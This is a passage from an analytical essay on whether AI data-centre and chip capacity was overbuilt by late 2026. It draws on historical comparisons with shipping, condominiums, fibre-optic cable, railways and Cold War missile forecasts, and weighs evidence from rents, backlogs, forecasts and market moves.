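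An invented example shows how underestimating competitors' orders leads shipowners to overbuild. Suppose there are 100 ships, and each costs $10 million a year to own and earns the same amount. Demand then jumps, and each ship's earnings double to $20 million. Each extra ship lowers every ship's earnings by $0.5 million, so 20 new ships would bring earnings back to $10 million. But if each owner allows for only half of what the others are ordering, together they order 40 ships, believing that the fleet will grow by 20. When all 40 arrive, each ship's earnings fall to zero.

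If ships arrived overnight, the same owners would do much less harm. After the first 20 deliveries, they would see earnings back at $10 million and stop buying. With a two-year lag, earnings stay at $20 million the whole time the shipyards are working, so the owners get no warning from the market.

Both findings can be true because they rest on different comparisons. Kalouptsidi compares the real industry with a hypothetical one without a construction lag, and finds the lag reduces investment. Greenwood and Hanson compare booms with slumps in the real industry, and find owners order too much in booms. A lag can discourage owners from ordering for many short booms and still make them misjudge their orders in the booms they do respond to. In terms of the three senses of overbuilding, long lead times in shipping seem to lead to planning errors in booms without raising average capacity.

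The two studies also make different assumptions about what owners know. The owners in Kalouptsidi's model understand how their industry behaves, including how others will respond, so her simulations can't show how many mistakes a shorter lag would prevent. Greenwood and Hanson's result might also arise because lenders and investors accept lower returns when times are good. In that case, owners could pay prices that would be too high in a slump without misjudging anything.

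Government support also caused some of the excess capacity. China set out in 2002 to become the world's largest shipbuilder and supported its shipyards with subsidies and generous loans. Kalouptsidi and two colleagues found that this support drew in inefficient shipyards and added to excess capacity. Kearns reports that the yards' long-term returns were only 18 per cent of what the subsidies cost.

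Freight rates can crash even when shipowners haven't ordered too many ships. In *Dry Bulk Shipping and the Evolution of Maritime Transport Costs, 1850-2020*, Jacks and Stuermer found that changes in demand explain far more of the long-run movement in freight rates than changes in the supply of ships. The collapse of 2008 would have hurt owners even if they had ordered sensibly, although the new ships made it last longer.

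### Condominiums in Vancouver

If waiting is valuable, property developers should delay building when prices are volatile, but delay less if a competitor might build next door first.

Bulan, Mayer and Somerville (2009), in *Irreversible investment, real options, and competition*, tested both predictions on 1,214 condominium projects built in Vancouver between 1979 and 1998. For projects not yet started, they estimated the chance of starting in a given period and how that chance changed with the volatility of local condominium prices. They separated risks particular to the local market from those it shared with financial markets.

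When local volatility rose by one standard deviation, the chance that a developer would start building fell by 13 per cent (for example, from 10 per cent to 8.7 per cent). A 9 per cent fall in condominium prices had about the same effect. A similar study of Seattle found an 11.3 per cent reduction in development.

Competition removed this caution. For the 5 per cent of units with the most potential competitors nearby, local volatility had virtually no effect on when developers built. But competition had little effect by itself, so developers with many competitors weren't rushing to build regardless of conditions.

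The effect of competition helps rule out the simpler explanation that small developers dislike risk. Most of the developers were small or medium-sized local firms that couldn't insure themselves against a fall in Vancouver prices, so they had good reason to be cautious, but they should have been just as cautious with competitors nearby. Bulan and colleagues argue that only the value of waiting explains why competition made a difference. This supports Grenadier and others who hold that the fear of being beaten to a market destroys that value.

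The study is less informative about lead times, because Bulan and colleagues didn't compare quick projects with slow ones. Every project in their sample was eventually built, so their results are about when developers built, not how much. But the results suggest that competition could make booms bigger if developers compete harder in good times, because they would then lose the caution they show in slumps.

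### Fibre-optic cable

In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable between cities. They had to get permission to dig along each route and then dig it, so they had to plan for the traffic they expected years later. Estimates of how much they laid range from about 40 million to more than 80 million miles of fibre. In 2001 and 2002, analysts estimated that less than 5 per cent of it was "lit", meaning it had equipment at each end and was carrying data.

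Many of the plans relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. It came from WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks, and the US Department of Commerce repeated it in 1998. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, checked the available figures that year and found that traffic was roughly doubling every year. Over three years, doubling every 100 days would multiply traffic about 2,000-fold, compared with eightfold for doubling every year.

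Coffman and Odlyzko found that traffic did grow at about the claimed rate in 1995 and 1996, when the public first came online in large numbers. People kept quoting the rate long after growth had slowed, and few outsiders had the data to correct them. A forecaster who extrapolated from Anthropic's monthly growth of 88 per cent in February 2026 would have made the same mistake.

Companies laying fibre had to forecast improvements in equipment as well as traffic. The Economist estimated in 2002 that the amount of fibre in the ground had grown fivefold between 1998 and 2001, while better equipment had raised the capacity of each strand a hundredfold, so total potential capacity had grown 500-fold. A company that forecast traffic perfectly would still have ended up with far too many strands if it had missed the improvement in equipment.

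Even so, the companies planned less badly than the small share of lit fibre suggests. Digging accounts for most of the cost of a new route. Suppose it costs $100 million to dig a trench, and a cable with plenty of spare strands costs $5 million more than one with just enough. The company should buy the bigger cable if there is more than a 5 per cent chance that it would otherwise have to dig again. That would be a good decision even though the company would probably have dark fibre for years. The duplicate trenches are better evidence of waste, because several companies dug along the same routes and each counted on winning much of the same traffic.

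Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel made the boom bigger by lending customers the money to buy their products. Some network owners also swapped capacity with each other and recorded the swaps as sales, which made demand look stronger than it was. When prices for carrying data collapsed, companies that owed fixed amounts to lenders couldn't pay. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 and WorldCom in July, though WorldCom had also committed a huge accounting fraud.

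The people who paid for the fibre were mostly not the ones who profited from it. Shareholders in the bankrupt companies lost almost everything, and lenders lost much of what they were owed. Global Crossing had spent billions on its network, and Singapore Technologies Telemedia bought 61.5 per cent of the company for $250 million. Google began buying dark fibre a few years after the crash, and video services later grew using bandwidth that the crash had made cheap.

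### Railways

Britain's railway boom of the 1840s followed a similar course. Parliament passed more than 260 railway Acts in 1846 alone. Investors could buy shares for a small deposit but had to pay the rest when the company asked for it, usually as construction progressed. Companies demanded many of these payments in 1847 and 1848, during a financial crisis, and shareholders had to sell other assets to pay them. By 1850 railway shares had lost about two-thirds of their peak value.

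About a third of the railways Parliament authorised never opened. But the rest roughly tripled the network to about 6,000 miles, and much of it was still in use a century later.

### The missile gap

Weapons planners have to forecast a rival's arsenal rather than customer demand. In the late 1950s American officials feared a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would have many more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. In February 1960 American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBMs ready to launch by mid-1961. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now usually put the number at about four.

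Robert McNamara became secretary of defence in January 1961, after a presidential campaign in which the missile gap was a prominent issue. In the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he recalled that he had not understood at the time that the Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency had made separate estimates of the Soviet missile force. The Air Force, which would operate the new American missiles, expected a larger Soviet force than the agency did.

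By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers, 656 launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers, according to McNamara's speech *Mutual Deterrence* (1967). More than 2,200 weapons were on constant alert, and he said 400 of them would be enough to destroy half of Soviet industry and over a third of the population.

McNamara explained the size of the force by the need to plan for a "worst plausible case". In 1961 the Soviet Union had few missiles, he said, but it had the factories to build many more within several years. The United States had no evidence that it would, but couldn't rule it out, and so built for that possibility. He admitted that with better information about Soviet plans, the country would not have needed such a large arsenal. In the terms used for AI capacity, he was saying that the United States had overbuilt without making a planning error.

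His explanation leaves out some of the politics. Analysts had corrected the missile gap estimates by September 1961, before Congress had paid for most of the missiles. The Air Force wanted many more than 1,000, and the historian Desmond Ball later argued that McNamara's number was partly a compromise with the generals and Congress. A mid-1960s newspaper report, *Russia Rushes ICBMs, U.S. Studies Own Pace*, described the military chiefs still asking for more missiles, a new bomber and a missile defence system. The people who wanted a bigger force would have wanted it even if lead times had been short, but long lead times gave them a respectable argument for it.

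McNamara didn't always buy against the worst case. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he rejected a plan to keep American deaths very low even in the heaviest possible Soviet attack, because it would be very expensive and probably wouldn't work.

### Wohlstetter's reply

By the early 1970s, many critics of American policy believed that the Pentagon always overestimated Soviet forces. They argued that it then built too much, and that by the time the smaller Soviet force appeared, the American one already existed or could no longer be cancelled. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, Wohlstetter (1974) tested the first claim by comparing 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers, taken from the defence secretary's annual statements between 1962 and 1972, with the numbers later counted.

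| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Middle of the range, as a share of the real number | Times the top of the range reached the real number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICBMs | 11 | 67 per cent | 2 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 74 per cent | 3 |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 91 per cent | 2 |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 77 per cent | 2 |

Even the top of the range was too low in 42 of the 51 forecasts. The forecasts also didn't improve as information accumulated. The Soviet Union had about 200 ICBMs in 1964 and 1965, and many Americans believed it didn't want to catch up. Two years later it had 570. Officials then expected the build-up to slow, but it didn't.

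The forecasters were good at predicting launchers whose construction had already begun. An ICBM launcher took about a year and a half to finish and a submarine launcher about two and a half, and the forecasts for these were within 3 per cent on average. But the forecasters couldn't tell what the Soviet Union would decide to build next. The total growth in the ICBM force, after allowing for launchers that analysts could already see, was three times what they had predicted.

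Wohlstetter also denied that overestimating a rival must lead to a larger order. If the threat looks big enough, a response may seem futile, as McNamara had argued about building a full missile defence. An underestimate can encourage spending by making an ambitious programme look feasible. In the Tullock contest, too, a lab often orders less when it expects its rivals to order more.

Wohlstetter wanted to undermine SALT I, the first strategic arms limitation agreement, and the policy of détente with the Soviet Union, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*. His motive is a reason to check which forecasts he chose, but it doesn't change the numbers. A bigger weakness is that most of the missile forecasts concern one build-up, so they are closer to one large mistake repeated every year than to dozens of separate mistakes.

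Wohlstetter's results don't contradict McNamara's account of 1961, because they cover later forecasts. He thought that officials sometimes guessed too high and sometimes too low, and that a public mistake in one direction encouraged the opposite mistake. Together, the two periods show that forecasts about a rival made several years ahead can be badly wrong in either direction, so they don't show that long lead times always make planners exaggerate.

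### Lead time and warning time

When a threat would take years to develop, the Pentagon could save money by preparing a response and waiting to deploy it. *Recommended FY67-71 SRF*, a planning document for 1967 to 1971, recommended developing devices to help American missiles get past Soviet defences, but deploying them only if needed, because the United States expected to detect a Soviet defence system early enough to respond. In late 1966, planners similarly concluded that the Chinese threat alone didn't yet justify producing a missile defence, because China would need longer to build a significant missile force than the United States would need to deploy the defence.

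A buyer has to act on a forecast about a rival only if its own lead time is longer than the warning it will get. A lab that already has a building with power can add chips within a year, so it can wait until satellite images show that a rival's site is well under way. A lab without a site would be too late if it waited that long, so it has to guess. Even a lab that can wait may not know who will use the chips being installed at the site it is watching, which was seldom a problem with Soviet missiles.

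### What AI has in common with these cases

AI companies share something with each of the earlier buyers, but no single case is a close match.

| Case | What AI shares | What is different |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bulk ships | Suppliers with full order books, and many orders arriving together | Hundreds of owners, none large enough to affect the market alone |
| Vancouver condominiums | Competitors who make waiting costly | Small projects with many possible buyers |
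| Fibre | Heavy debt, loans from suppliers and fast-improving equipment | Spare fibre cost little to add and could wait for years |
| Railways | Investors who commit long before they pay | Track that stayed useful for generations |
| Missiles | A few rivals guessing at one another's plans | No sales to lose, and taxpayers who cover the cost |

AI labs face two kinds of rivalry that were separate in the older cases. A shipowner who underestimates competitors' orders buys too much, because their ships will push down the price of freight. A weapons planner who overestimates a rival may buy too much to keep up. Rival labs' capacity both lowers the price of AI services and helps them train better models. A lab can therefore order too much by underestimating its rivals if it is thinking mainly about prices, or by overestimating them if it is thinking mainly about staying at the frontier.

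AI labs should be less likely than shipowners to overlook what their competitors are planning to buy, because they have only a handful of large competitors to follow rather than hundreds, and those competitors announce many of their plans. But labs can still misjudge one another, just as analysts misjudged how much the biggest technology companies would spend in 2027 when they made their first estimates.

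Fibre is the most popular comparison and the most misleading about what happens after a crash. Fibre left unused in 2002 could carry data just as well in 2010, and better equipment at each end made it more useful. Chips lose value even when idle. If a gigawatt of AI capacity sat unused for five years, its $30 billion of computing hardware would lose about $22 billion of its value on Epoch AI's trend. Its $14 billion of buildings and power equipment would lose only $3.5 billion if they last 20 years.

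Telecoms companies laid far more fibre than they needed, but they could leave it dark and wait for customers before buying the equipment to light it. The closest equivalent in AI is an empty building with a power connection, which a company can build early while waiting to buy the chips. If it fills the building with chips and the customers don't come, whoever buys the site out of bankruptcy will have only a few years to find a use for the chips, which make up most of what the first owner paid for.

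## Judging whether too much has been built

In 2002, it was easy to see that most American fibre was unused. Excess AI capacity is harder to spot, because a lab with too few customers can use its spare chips for research, and an owner with too few tenants can lower the rent until someone takes the chips. Analysts therefore have to rely on indirect measures, which conflicted in early December 2026.

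### Busy chips and falling rents

Utilisation, the share of capacity in use, is the most obvious measure of overbuilding but one of the least helpful. Suppose a lab rents 100 chips and runs jobs on 90 of them, at 40 per cent of their maximum speed. The chips' owner can report utilisation of 100 per cent because all of them are rented, the lab can report 90 per cent, and an engineer who also accounts for speed can report 36 per cent. None of these figures shows whether the work was worth its cost, and companies rarely publish them for all their chips.

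A surplus would also be slow to show up in utilisation. Each chip in a standard Nvidia rack uses about 1.6 kilowatts including cooling, which costs 16 cents an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. An owner who has already bought the chip gains by renting it out for anything above the cost of that electricity plus a little for staff. The newest chips still rented for several dollars an hour in November, so owners would cut rents a long way before they switched anything off.

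According to Asianet Newsable's *Gartner Warns $3.5 Trillion AI Investments In Jeopardy*, John Lovelock, chief forecaster at the research firm Gartner, told CNBC in October that compute supply already exceeded demand and that companies were giving a lot of it away in free services. Anthropic's accounts don't fit that description. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude accounted for at most $640 million, or 7 per cent, of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026. Lovelock's description may be more accurate for OpenAI, which has many more free users.

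Rents are more informative, because they show what another hour of computing is worth to the next customer. The 48 per cent rise that Broadband Breakfast reported in April was for Blackwell chips, the generation after Nvidia's H100. An hour cost $2.75 in February and $4.08 two months later, according to Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist. The neocloud CoreWeave also raised its prices by 20 per cent and its minimum contract from one year to three. The price of a one-year contract for the older H100 rose too, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March, according to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described "a run on GPUs".

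Rents kept rising into the autumn, then began to fall. While they were still rising, the neocloud Nebius raised its hourly rates by 17 to 21 per cent from 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

| Chip | Period | Change in rent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H200 | January to late October 2026 | +160 per cent |
| B200 (Blackwell) | January to late October 2026 | +120 per cent |
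| H100 | January to late October 2026 | +35 per cent |
| B200, by the hour | 8 to 24 November 2026 | −8.8 per cent |
| B300 and GB300 (newer Blackwells), on contract | November 2026 | −10 per cent |

The figures for January to October come from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as Asianet Newsable reported in *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January. Andreessen Horowitz used data from Ornn, a start-up that also brokers chip rentals, and its crypto fund led a $33 million investment in Ornn in June, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*. Both firms have a reason to present chips as an asset that holds its value, though Nebius's price list also suggests that chips are holding their value.

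The size of a price rise also depends on the starting date. Tunguz put the B200's rental price at $2.31 in early March and $4.95 in late April, an increase of 114 per cent. Measured from February's $2.75, the rise is 80 per cent. Most chips never reach the open market because labs rent them under long private contracts, so SemiAnalysis has to combine advertised prices with its own surveys of contracts, as its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* explains.

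An 8.8 per cent fall after a rise of 120 per cent would leave the B200 at about twice its January price, which hardly suggests a glut. Falling prices on longer contracts are more worrying for owners. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, citing The Information, reported that an executive at a company that runs AI models for customers said multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40 per cent within weeks. Another buyer, Eugene Cheah of Featherless AI, had just signed leases of three to five years at up to 20 per cent below October's average. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reported that SemiAnalysis put the average fall for contracts on the newest Blackwells at 10 per cent and said that for many contracts it was the first monthly fall it had seen.

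The hourly price of a multi-year rental contract can fall while chips are still scarce, because it depends on what people expect rents to be later. Suppose renting a chip for an hour costs $5 this year, and everyone expects it to cost $4 next year and $3 the year after. A three-year contract should then cost about $4 an hour. If expectations drop to $2 and then $1, the contract price falls by a third to $2.67, although this year's price has not changed. A fall in long-contract prices is therefore an early but unreliable warning of overbuilding, since the expectations may be wrong.

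Elon Musk of SpaceX said that rents were falling only for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips where network speed hardly matters, and rising significantly for large, well-connected blocks. SpaceX rents out chips, so he has an interest in saying this. It cut Blackwell rents for smaller customers from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. But Musk was also asking other owners to rent him GB300 systems that were already running, for his chatbot Grok. A market can have unwanted small blocks and a shortage of large ones at the same time, because nobody can train a frontier model on chips scattered across twenty buildings.

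### Empty buildings and full order books

Data-centre vacancy is the share of finished space that has no tenant. Landlords usually sign a tenant before they build, so vacancy can stay near zero even when the tenant has no use for the space. Vacancy also counts an old building that can't cool modern racks the same as one that can. The remaining evidence points to a shortage of buildings with power. According to The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in November 2025 that he might have chips in inventory "that I can't plug in". When OpenAI decided against expanding at Abilene, Microsoft took the site next door.

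An order backlog is revenue that customers have promised but not yet paid. Google Cloud's backlog nearly doubled in one quarter to $462 billion in early 2026. CoreWeave's is $132.5 billion, which would take nine years to work through at its third-quarter revenue of $3.66 billion, according to figures in *CoreWeave Aktie bricht um 13 Prozent ein* (2026).

These promises depend on a few customers. *KI-Beben an der Wall Street* (2026) cites estimates that OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's backlog. If OpenAI's sales stay flat, the backlog will look just as large until OpenAI renegotiates, so its size gives no warning of trouble.

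A backlog also leaves out what the supplier must spend to earn it. CoreWeave still has to buy many of the chips its customers are waiting for. Its chief executive, Mike Intrator, told staff in October that the backlog more than supported the company's debts, which were about $47 billion at the end of September. That is true on paper, but it doesn't account for the cost of those chips. SB Energy, SoftBank's data-centre developer, has contracts that could bring in $430 billion, largely from OpenAI. It needs $174 billion of capital to fulfil them and has not completed any data centres, according to Hindustan Times.

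### Revenue, write-downs and borrowing costs

Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on compute is the best public measure of whether a lab's capacity pays for itself. It rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to about $1.72 in the third quarter, based on compute's 58 per cent share of revenue.

A fall like that in the ratio could come from either a surplus or a shortage of chips, and we can't tell which from the ratio. If new chips arrive before there are customers to use them, the lab spends more for the same revenue. But a lab short of chips also spends more when it rents them at short notice. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss partly on such rentals.

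Some comparisons of revenue with spending exaggerate the problem because they set one year's revenue against the full cost of equipment that will work for years. The Business Times compares the $60 billion to $70 billion a year that Microsoft and Amazon earn from AI with about $400 billion of capital spending in 2026. Spread over 5.5 years, that spending comes to $73 billion a year, close to their current AI revenue, though next year's purchases will add to that annual cost and electricity is extra.

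An owner writes down equipment by lowering its value in the accounts to what it is now worth. Owners do this late because American rules require it only when the equipment's expected earnings, ignoring interest, fall below its value in the accounts. A chip recorded at $20,000 that is expected to earn $5,000 a year for four years needs no write-down, although its owner makes no profit.

Companies also choose how quickly to depreciate their servers. Meta extended the assumed life of most of its servers to 5.5 years in January 2025, which cut that year's depreciation by $2.92 billion, as Feeley (2026) notes in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*. Critics suspect that such long lives hide losses. The chips do last physically. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites an American research cluster that replaced fewer than 1 per cent of its H100s a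 year, and Google ran its P100 chips for nine years. It is less clear how long they keep their economic value, but 5.5 years is not wildly generous. After three years Meta would value a chip at 45 per cent of its cost, and on Epoch AI's trend a buyer could then match its performance for 46 per cent of that cost.

Old chips have also stayed in use. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that freely available models support demand for them, because the cheapest of these models can complete a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. Because H100 rents were well above their January level, few owners had a reason to write down the value of their chips in 2026, though a long fall in rents would change that quickly.

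A company's borrowing costs reflect how likely lenders think it is to default. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded about 18 per cent in late November. The American government was then paying under 5 per cent on ten-year debt. If lenders expect to recover 40 cents in the dollar after a default, a premium of 13 points would compensate them for roughly a one-in-five chance of default each year. Some of the premium is payment for bearing risk, on top of expected losses, so their estimate is probably lower.

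Yet banks were preparing to lend CoreWeave another $4.5 billion, secured on chips and on a contract with Meta. Lenders can consider CoreWeave a poor risk when its own credit backs a loan and a good one when Meta's does. An 18 per cent yield is strong evidence that CoreWeave has borrowed too much, but little evidence of how many chips the world needs.

### How strong is the case for a shortage?

Anthropic said in its prospectus that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". Together with the spring rise in chip rental prices and the jump in Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute, this is good evidence that AI companies had too little capacity in the first half of 2026. But the three facts are not independent. Claude's sudden popularity increased Anthropic's revenue from the chips it had, left it short of chips, and led it to rent chips, which helped push up rental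 prices.

Other companies were also short of computing capacity. OpenAI scaled back its video generator Sora to free compute for its main services. Vlad Galabov of Omdia said AI companies could have earned more with more capacity, and he thought any bubble would be in the stock market rather than in the demand for chips.

By December the case that compute was scarce had weakened. Some AI companies were trying to offload capacity they had agreed to rent, and at one trading event for chip contracts 59 per cent of the participants were sellers and 23 per cent were buyers. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s from SpaceX, which seems odd for a company short of compute. Anthropic may be replacing old chips with new ones, since it expected SpaceX's full capacity in December and more from Broadcom in 2027, but a lab desperate for compute would keep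 both.

### Gartner's $8.5 trillion

The best-known argument that too much is being built is a forecast Gartner published in mid-October. Gartner estimates that owners of AI data centres will need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12 per cent return, but expects them to earn no more than $3.6 trillion. IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026) reproduces Gartner's statement almost in full, including a warning that owners could face write-downs on more than $3.5 trillion of equipment by the end of 2030.

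The cut-off date matters most. Gartner puts capital spending at $7.5 trillion from 2025 to 2030, according to UA.News' *Gartner forecasts $4.9 trillion AI investment gap by 2030*, and annual spending approaches $2 trillion by the end of that period. Since $8.5 trillion is only $1 trillion more than that total, Gartner seems to expect owners to recover nearly all of their money by 2030. They would have to recover the cost of a chip bought in 2030 within months.

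The table below instead counts only the cost of the part of the equipment's life that owners will have used by the end of 2030. It assumes spending rises from $0.5 trillion in 2025 and $1 trillion in 2026 to $1.85 trillion in 2030.

| Method | Revenue needed through 2030 |
| --- | --- |
| Gartner's figure | $8.5 trillion |
| Everything lasts five years, 12 per cent return | $5 trillion |
| Chips last five years, buildings and power equipment 20 years, 12 per cent return | $4.3 trillion |
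| Everything lasts five years, no return | $3.6 trillion |

Electricity and staff would add to the last three. The $4.9 trillion gap shrinks to around $1 trillion plus running costs. On Gartner's revenue forecast, owners would roughly cover the wear on their equipment and earn nothing for their investors. That would still be a very poor result, but most of the supposed shortfall would be the value of equipment with years of use left.

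Revenue is harder to check. UA.News, citing Fortune, reports that Gartner forecasts total AI revenue of $4.4 trillion, with at most 30 per cent going towards data centres and chips. That is at most $1.3 trillion, far less than the $3.6 trillion in Gartner's own statement, so the two figures must measure different things. Gartner's count of enterprise and consumer AI revenue may also leave out the extra advertising that Meta sells because its chips improve its recommendations. Early forecasts of Anthropic's sales were far too low, so any revenue forecast for 2030 needs a wide margin of error.

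Other forecasters have reached similar conclusions. Citi expects $8.9 trillion of capital spending and $3.3 trillion of AI revenue from 2026 to 2030, according to the Software Strategies Blog. The consultancy Bain says the industry needs to earn $6 trillion a year by 2031, of which existing services might supply $1.8 trillion, as Business Standard reported in *Global AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion to justify data centres*. SiliconANGLE's *AI factories face a long payback period but trillions in upside* (2025) had earlier forecast that annual revenue would overtake spending in 2032. Gartner itself thinks owners could reach their 12 per cent return at the end of 2032 at the earliest. All these forecasters expect the money to come back late, if at all. Their projections assume that companies keep spending at the planned rate, which companies can stop doing.

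### What the sell-offs measured

Share prices fell three times in the autumn. In the week to 16 October, when Gartner published its forecast, the Nasdaq lost 4 per cent and CoreWeave more than 25 per cent. That week, analysts at Barclays estimated that businesses were spending only 5 per cent of their technology budgets on AI, and attributed much of the apparent growth in hardware sales to high component prices, according to ITPro's *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom*.

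The S&P 500 fell 4.4 per cent in early November after midterm voters backed limits on data centres, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months as data centre backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Limits on building make existing capacity scarcer, so the drop is not evidence of a glut.

The fall on 4 December followed news of OpenAI's missed sales target. Companies that depend on OpenAI mostly lost more. CoreWeave fell 12.2 per cent, Oracle 9.4, Microsoft 3.7 and Meta 0.3, while Anthropic rose 4.1. Investors seem to have worried more about whether OpenAI could pay its suppliers than about whether people want AI. The pattern isn't perfect, since the neoclouds Nebius and Iren each fell 11 per cent, and Nvidia was also dealing with separate problems. *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Nvidia was about to miss the deadline for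 a quarterly filing while regulators looked into possible accounting issues.

Neoclouds have suffered most because they borrow to buy chips that take years to pay for themselves. CoreWeave's revenue grew by 168 per cent in a year, but its shares have fallen by about two-thirds from their peak. Nebius needs about $250 billion to build 5 gigawatts and had raised a fifth of it by September. Gartner expects more than 80 per cent of neoclouds to stop operating independently by 2030, though in June it had forecast that neoclouds would take 20 per cent of a $267 billion market in that year (Gartner, 2026). Both forecasts can be right if a few survivors absorb the rest. When a neocloud fails, its lenders or a buyer will usually keep the chips running, so shareholders' losses don't show how much capacity is idle.

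### Whether there is a bubble is a different question

A bubble is a matter of prices, so a company's shares can be too expensive even while every chip it owns is in use. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, a study from May 2026, defines the bubble in an asset as the part of its price that future earnings can't justify. It proposes a five-part method in which an analyst works out how exposed a company is to AI, estimates what the company should be worth, tests its share price for explosive growth, measures hype and share sales, and checks whether its capital spending can pay for itself.

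The study compares price with value by subtracting the logarithm of estimated value from the logarithm of the market price. A large and growing difference is a warning. The tests for explosive growth check for periods in which a price rises faster the higher it gets. They can't prove a bubble, because the earnings of a young industry may also grow explosively.

The most useful check for judging capacity is payback: each year's AI revenue should cover the capital cost divided by the equipment's life, plus running costs and a return on the capital. For a gigawatt that costs $44 billion, the hardware comes to $6 billion a year over five years and the rest to $0.7 billion a year over 20. A 12 per cent return adds $5.3 billion in the first year, and electricity and staff add perhaps $1 billion, so the owner needs about $13 billion that year. Amodei estimates that labs pay $10 billion to $15 billion,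 a range that includes this figure. If rents on new contracts really fell by a third from the middle of his range, an owner who had already bought the chips would get about $8 billion, roughly $5 billion too little.

The study concludes that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". It finds the largest chip and cloud companies better supported by earnings than private labs, small software firms and speculative data-centre projects. It organises the question sensibly but adds little new evidence, because it designs tests without running them and bases its conclusion on published evidence. Its estimates of value would also depend on guesses about margins and chip lives, and it predates the autumn's falls in rents and share prices.

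### Projects that exist only on paper

Analysts at Janus Henderson expect companies to build only 84 of the 157 gigawatts they have announced for 2030 (54 per cent), according to a podcast that Phillips cites in *Wall Street’s $800 Billion AI Data Center Bet Is Showing Cracks*. Bernstein's analysts thought in October that about 35 per cent of the American pipeline was credible. The two estimates cover different lists of projects, so the analysts do not necessarily disagree.

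BloombergNEF's forecasts suggest a similar discount. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the announced American pipeline grew by 101 gigawatts, while BloombergNEF raised its forecast of American capacity in 2030 by about 40 gigawatts, to 118.

A long list of planned projects can coexist with a shortage of working sites, because developers list more sites than they mean to use. Suppose ten developers each have a customer for one gigawatt, and each applies for permits and power at five one-gigawatt sites. The list shows 50 gigawatts, which looks like a surplus of 40, but the developers intend to build only 10 in total. If three of them fail at all five of their sites, only 7 gigawatts open, leaving a shortage of 3.

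A shortage lengthens the list of announced data centres, because high rents give landowners with no customer and no power a reason to announce a project and hope for a buyer. Sites are scarce partly because more than 1,000 American communities tried to restrict AI infrastructure in 2026, and because regulators have refused to connect some sites to the grid unless they supply their own electricity. Nscale plans to run nearly 500,000 advanced chips but had 25,000 working in August.

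Paper projects, which are announced but never built, cause overbuilding only when somebody spends money because of them. A utility may build a power line for a site that never opens, or a memory maker may add a factory for chips that nobody will install. Paper projects also inflate forecasts such as Gartner's, which starts from announced spending. If companies drop a third of their plans, owners will need less revenue to cover their costs, and suppliers who prepared for the whole amount will bear part of the loss.

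### Chips, buildings, power and factories

The three senses of overbuilding give different answers for each layer of the supply chain.

| Layer | Idle capacity | Planning error | Collective excess | Early sign of a surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Pockets since November | Unproved | Plausible | Lower multi-year rents, subletting |
| Buildings | No sign where there is power | Likely at some speculative sites | Unproved | Tenants declining later phases |
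| Power | No sign | Possible where utilities trust the queue | Unproved | Buyers giving up turbine orders |
| Chip and memory factories | Too early for new ones | Possible | Doubtful while memory is scarce | Falling memory prices |

The evidence of idle chip capacity is recent and local. A lab with more chips than it can use profitably would probably try to sublet them before cancelling orders, and some companies are now subletting theirs. It is more plausible that the industry as a whole has built too much, but showing this would require knowing how much of the revenue from new chips came from rivals' customers, which no lab publishes. OpenAI's missed target does not prove a planning error either.

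Buildings with power are still scarce, so the first sign of a surplus would be tenants turning down the later phases of a site. Developers who bought remote land without a route to power may already have planned badly, but their land adds no working capacity. Power equipment is even further from a surplus, because turbine makers have orders for years ahead and a buyer who no longer needed a turbine could probably transfer its place in the queue to a utility.

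Chip and memory factories face the most delayed risk. Many of those now under construction will reach full output in 2028 or later, so their owners can learn little from today's shortage about the market they will sell into. Nvidia had $119 billion of supply-related commitments in the spring. If labs cut their orders in 2027, Nvidia would have to renegotiate or pay for parts it no longer needed, and memory makers would lose orders next. The double counting that Altman described in November could therefore leave factories idle even if every lab had ordered sensibly.

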